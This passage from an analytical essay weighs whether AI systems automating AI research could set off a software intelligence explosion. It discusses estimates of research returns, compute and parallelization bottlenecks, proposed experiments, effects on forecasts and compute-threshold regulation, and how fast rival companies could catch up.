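Chess has by far the best data. The team had 255 measurements of the strength of the open-source program Stockfish and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. The shortcut gives an r of 2.4 for chess, almost three times the careful estimate. For the first four fields, the team had only one average rate of progress per field and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. Chess is the only field with a central estimate below 1, although its margin of error extends above 1.

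Eth and Davidson started from the figure for computer vision. They raised it by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as post-training and running models faster, and plausibly by another factor of two for entirely new abilities. This gave an r of roughly 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which researchers in this scenario would lack. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values both below and above 1, so it does not settle the question. An r well above 1 would not be unusual for a technology, since Davidson had earlier estimated about 5 for graphics chips.

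*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models from OpenAI's growth. From late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget. With that weighting, the natural logarithm of research effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew threefold a year, which is an increase of 1.1 in its natural logarithm. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an r of about 0.95.

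The value of r depends heavily on the assumed rate of past progress. The older estimate for pre-training is threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, as Ho now thinks, the logarithm of the yearly gain rises from 1.1 to 2.3 and r rises to 2.0. At 1.6-fold, the rate Gundlach found with data and model size fixed, r would be 0.4. With these inputs, r reaches the dividing line of 1 at a gain of about 3.2 times a year, in the middle of the disputed range. Ho writes in his essay for Epoch AI that moving from threefold to tenfold should raise r "several-fold", but the logarithm rises only 2.1-fold.

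Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

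The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, but most of these rates, including the threefold and tenfold figures, describe the compute needed to train one. A training gain helps the loop only if the company uses it to make a researcher that is more capable or takes less compute to run, and nobody knows how large that improvement would be. Twice as much effective training compute may produce a researcher worth more than two of the old ones, or less. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

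### Whether the researchers would run out of chips

The basic loop assumes that research needs only labour, but experiments also need chips, and the supply of chips would not grow with the number of researchers. The simplest correction is to use a formula like Greenblatt's from the last section, with one exponent for labour and one for compute. If compute is fixed, only labour grows, so r must be multiplied by the labour exponent. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour and brings all their estimates of r below 1.

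The table compares this labour exponent with Greenblatt's and with the one implied by Anthropic's April estimate, using OpenAI's growth figures.

| Labour exponent | r at fixed compute if efficiency rose 3× a year | r at fixed compute if it rose 10× a year | Past yearly gain at which r would be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 0.57 | 1.20 | 7× |
| 0.33 (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.32 | 0.67 | 32× |
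| 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | 0.17 | 0.36 | 600× |

If the past rate was threefold a year, there is no explosion in any row. At tenfold a year, the answer depends on the exponent, and the results of 1.20 and 0.67 are close to the two cases worked through above. But the doubling time would change more slowly than in those cases, because labour now has a weaker effect. With λ = 1, each doubling would take 6% less time than the last at an exponent of 0.55, and 12% more at 0.33. Scher's catch-up rate of 60 times a year would pass the threshold in the second row, but it does not describe progress at the frontier.

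The correction assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute at a steady exchange rate. The table sets the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another, to exactly 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the result depends heavily on this value. If σ is above 1, extra labour can eventually do without extra compute, and the original threshold of r = 1 returns. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, and in that case a constant human staff could produce one too. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

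Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two can easily replace each other, a company should respond by buying far more compute per employee. The companies did so, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, replacing the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, since small experiments may not be informative enough. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

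Neither result is strong evidence, and the second is especially weak. The data consist of 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the data cannot show companies cutting back on them as models grew and each experiment took much more compute. The finding that companies cannot do without large experiments therefore largely follows from the assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

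Even if compute limits how much AI researchers can speed up software progress, that limit could be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold. A year of progress would then take 12 days, at least until ideas became much harder to find. The limit depends heavily on σ. If labour and compute have equal weight, it is about 32-fold at σ = 0.83 but only 2-fold at σ = 0.5.

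Eth and Davidson also reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a training recipe becomes ten times as efficient, researchers can train ten times as many models of a given ability on the same chips, so the number of experiments they can run grows along with the number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation does not include this effect, because a company with a better recipe usually trains a better model with the same compute, and an experiment at that model's full size uses as many operations as before. The disagreement is therefore about whether tests on small models are enough. If methods must be tested at full size, a fixed supply of chips is a severe constraint rather than a mild one.

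Eth and Davidson are optimistic about small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was scaling up a recipe whose behaviour it already knew, which is easier than telling whether a new idea will still help at scale. Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The method that Claude agents found in Anthropic's supervision project had the same problem. However, researchers needed little compute to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

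Training time could also slow the loop, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Training time would therefore delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### Progress that came from bigger training runs

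In his essay, Ho also objects that estimates of r credit all past efficiency gains to research, when some may have come from using old ideas, such as the Transformer, at a larger scale. AI systems doing research with a fixed number of chips would get no further gains of that kind.

Forethought's estimates for 2017 to 2025 imply that with compute held fixed, the efficiency gain would have been half as large on a logarithmic scale, so r should be about half as large too. If efficiency has improved tenfold a year, this lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r from 2.0 to about 1.0, before any allowance for experiment compute. Even 1.0 may be too high, because most of the gain at fixed compute came from one change, the switch to the Transformer.

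Ho considers whether automated researchers could get around the problem by finding a new design whose advantage grows even faster with compute, or many small improvements that work at any scale. He doubts that either is easy, since people would probably have found such things already, but admits that a very large number of brilliant automated researchers might succeed. The objection is also weaker if recent progress came mostly from data, because AI systems could write better exercises, filter text and build training environments on the chips they already have.

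Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think. He gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. In the basic model, an improvement that large would require an r of only 1.07 if the first doubling took one month, or 1.33 if it took two. His estimate is therefore low more because he doubts the model than because he is confident that r is far below 1.

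### How many researchers can work at once

Another weakness of Jones's equation is that it puts no limit on the speed of progress. It allows for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but it still implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast.

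Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there is always a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements in several successive rounds.

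AI research has two limits of this kind. Many experiments consist of steps that depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each experiment. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's teams of coordinated agents as an example. Better technology raises this limit, but developing it takes research too.

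What happens after automation depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may give a permanently higher rate of progress that never accelerates without limit.

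In this model, an explosion on fixed chips still requires an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Estimates from past growth cannot show whether an r above 1 would lead to an explosion, because human research teams have seldom been large enough to reach the limit.

Trammell also lists reasons why AI researchers might achieve more than an estimate based only on their number would predict. They could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and they can share code and results without years of training. They may also be easier to diversify than human researchers. Current models, however, are too similar. Most of the models in Prime Intellect's contest had the same ideas, and METR's agents gained little from a second attempt. A million copies of such a model might find little more than a thousand would, whatever the value of r.

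### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that analyzing existing data further will reveal little and that the next step is to run experiments. Historical records cannot show how fast research would have gone with many more researchers and the same amount of compute, because companies increased both together.

Ho and Whitfill first propose measuring how much progress comes from data rather than algorithms. Patel and Han have since done this for small models and found that data contributed more. Ho and Whitfill say such a result could make an explosion less likely, but add that AI systems might be good at improving data. An experiment comparing text selected by AI agents with text selected by people would make the finding more informative.

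They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would measure the exponent, whose values in the table above come from guesses and budgets. For example, if researchers with ten times the compute made twice as much progress, progress would be proportional to compute raised to the power 0.3. Random assignment would avoid the kind of selection bias that Whitfill identified in historical data.

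A third experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. It is the hardest to do, because only a few companies could afford a convincing test at frontier scale, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

Trammell proposes measuring the limits on dividing up work by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The limit would be the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit can rise. Every group has to start from the same recipe, or the results will mix the effect of duplicated work with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The experiment is affordable, since a hundred agents would use about $570,000 of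 chip time at the price of Fable 5's winning run.

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay argued that studying the obstacles to automating real research, such as how much data models need to learn a new skill, would be better. Such studies would help predict when AI can do the research, but not what happens afterwards. A forecast requires both, and the experiments above concern only what happens afterwards.

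### Forecasts based on past trends

Small changes in the assumed rate of progress already move forecasts by years. Cotra once forecast a median date of around 2050 for AI as capable as people. According to Ho's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander later argued that this date might be more than a decade too late because the forecast underestimated the pace of software progress.

Automated research would cause a different forecasting error, because it would change the trend itself. The rate of progress under human researchers depended on how fast staff and compute were growing, and that growth may not continue. Suppose efficiency had been rising fourfold a year and AI then took over the research with r at 0.7. Extending the old trend would underestimate the first year's progress by a factor of 11, and extending the first year's trend would then overestimate the second year's progress by about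 the same factor. A single year of very fast progress is therefore poor evidence of an explosion. Better evidence would be that each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last with compute held constant.

Slower growth in compute would, by contrast, slow efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to build it. On that assumption, a cluster expected around 2030 on the present trend would arrive around 2035. Companies could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other uses, but that could leave fewer for experiments. Efficiency gains under human researchers have benefited from abundant experiments and ever-larger training runs, so forecasts that extend those gains may be too high if AI researchers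 do not make up the difference.

### Rules based on fixed amounts of compute

Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Any efficiency gain weakens such a rule, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute and stay below the threshold. If regulators set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to catch models with some dangerous ability, and efficiency triples each year, developers can reach that ability with 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years. This takes one year if efficiency grows tenfold annually, and a little over three months if it doubles every month. Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but at the fastest rate they would have to halve it every month and would soon cover many harmless models.

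The leading company would stay above the threshold with every new model if it kept using all its chips, so the rule would still apply to it. But training compute would no longer indicate how capable a model was, since two models trained a few months apart with the same compute could differ enormously in capability. If the rule took effect only when a company released a model, it also would not cover systems that the company used for its own research.

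Forethought therefore recommends monitoring the research directly. Companies would measure their software progress and report it to trusted outsiders, and would test whether a new model can automate research before training or releasing it. They would also agree in advance not to exceed some pace of progress, such as five times the recent rate, without stronger security and outside oversight. Anthropic has a similar but stricter threshold of twice the earlier pace. The pace is hard to measure in practice, and METR's assessment of Anthropic left a wide range of possible speed-ups even with access to staff and internal data.

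Compute would still matter to regulators. If experiments are the bottleneck, the number of chips a company has for research would be one of the best guides to how fast it can progress, and a much better one than the size of a single training run.

### How soon others catch up

Efficiency gains now spread quickly through distillation, published research and people who change jobs. If AI did the research, fewer ideas would leave with staff because, as Trammell points out, AI systems will presumably not quit to start rival companies.

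The value of a head start depends on r. Imagine two companies with the same number of chips, one of which automates its research six months before the other and shares nothing. With the first doubling again taking a month, the leader is ahead by the following factors when the second company begins and six months later:

| r | Leader's advantage when the second company begins | Leader's advantage six months later |
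|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14× | 3.3× |
| 1 | 64× | 64× |
| 1.2 | 590× | beyond what the formula can describe |

Below the threshold, the second company catches up because the leader has already found the easy improvements and is slowing down. Above it, the gap grows until the leader approaches the physical limits. Dario Amodei had this growing gap in mind when he wrote, in a passage Whitfill and Wu quote, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

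The comparison assumes equal chips and perfect secrecy, and either assumption could be wrong. If experiments need a lot of compute, a follower with more chips could overtake a leader with better software. If the leader sells access to its best model, customers can use it to automate research on their own training recipes, as well as train on its answers. In that case automated research could help the followers more than the leader, because they still have easier improvements to find.
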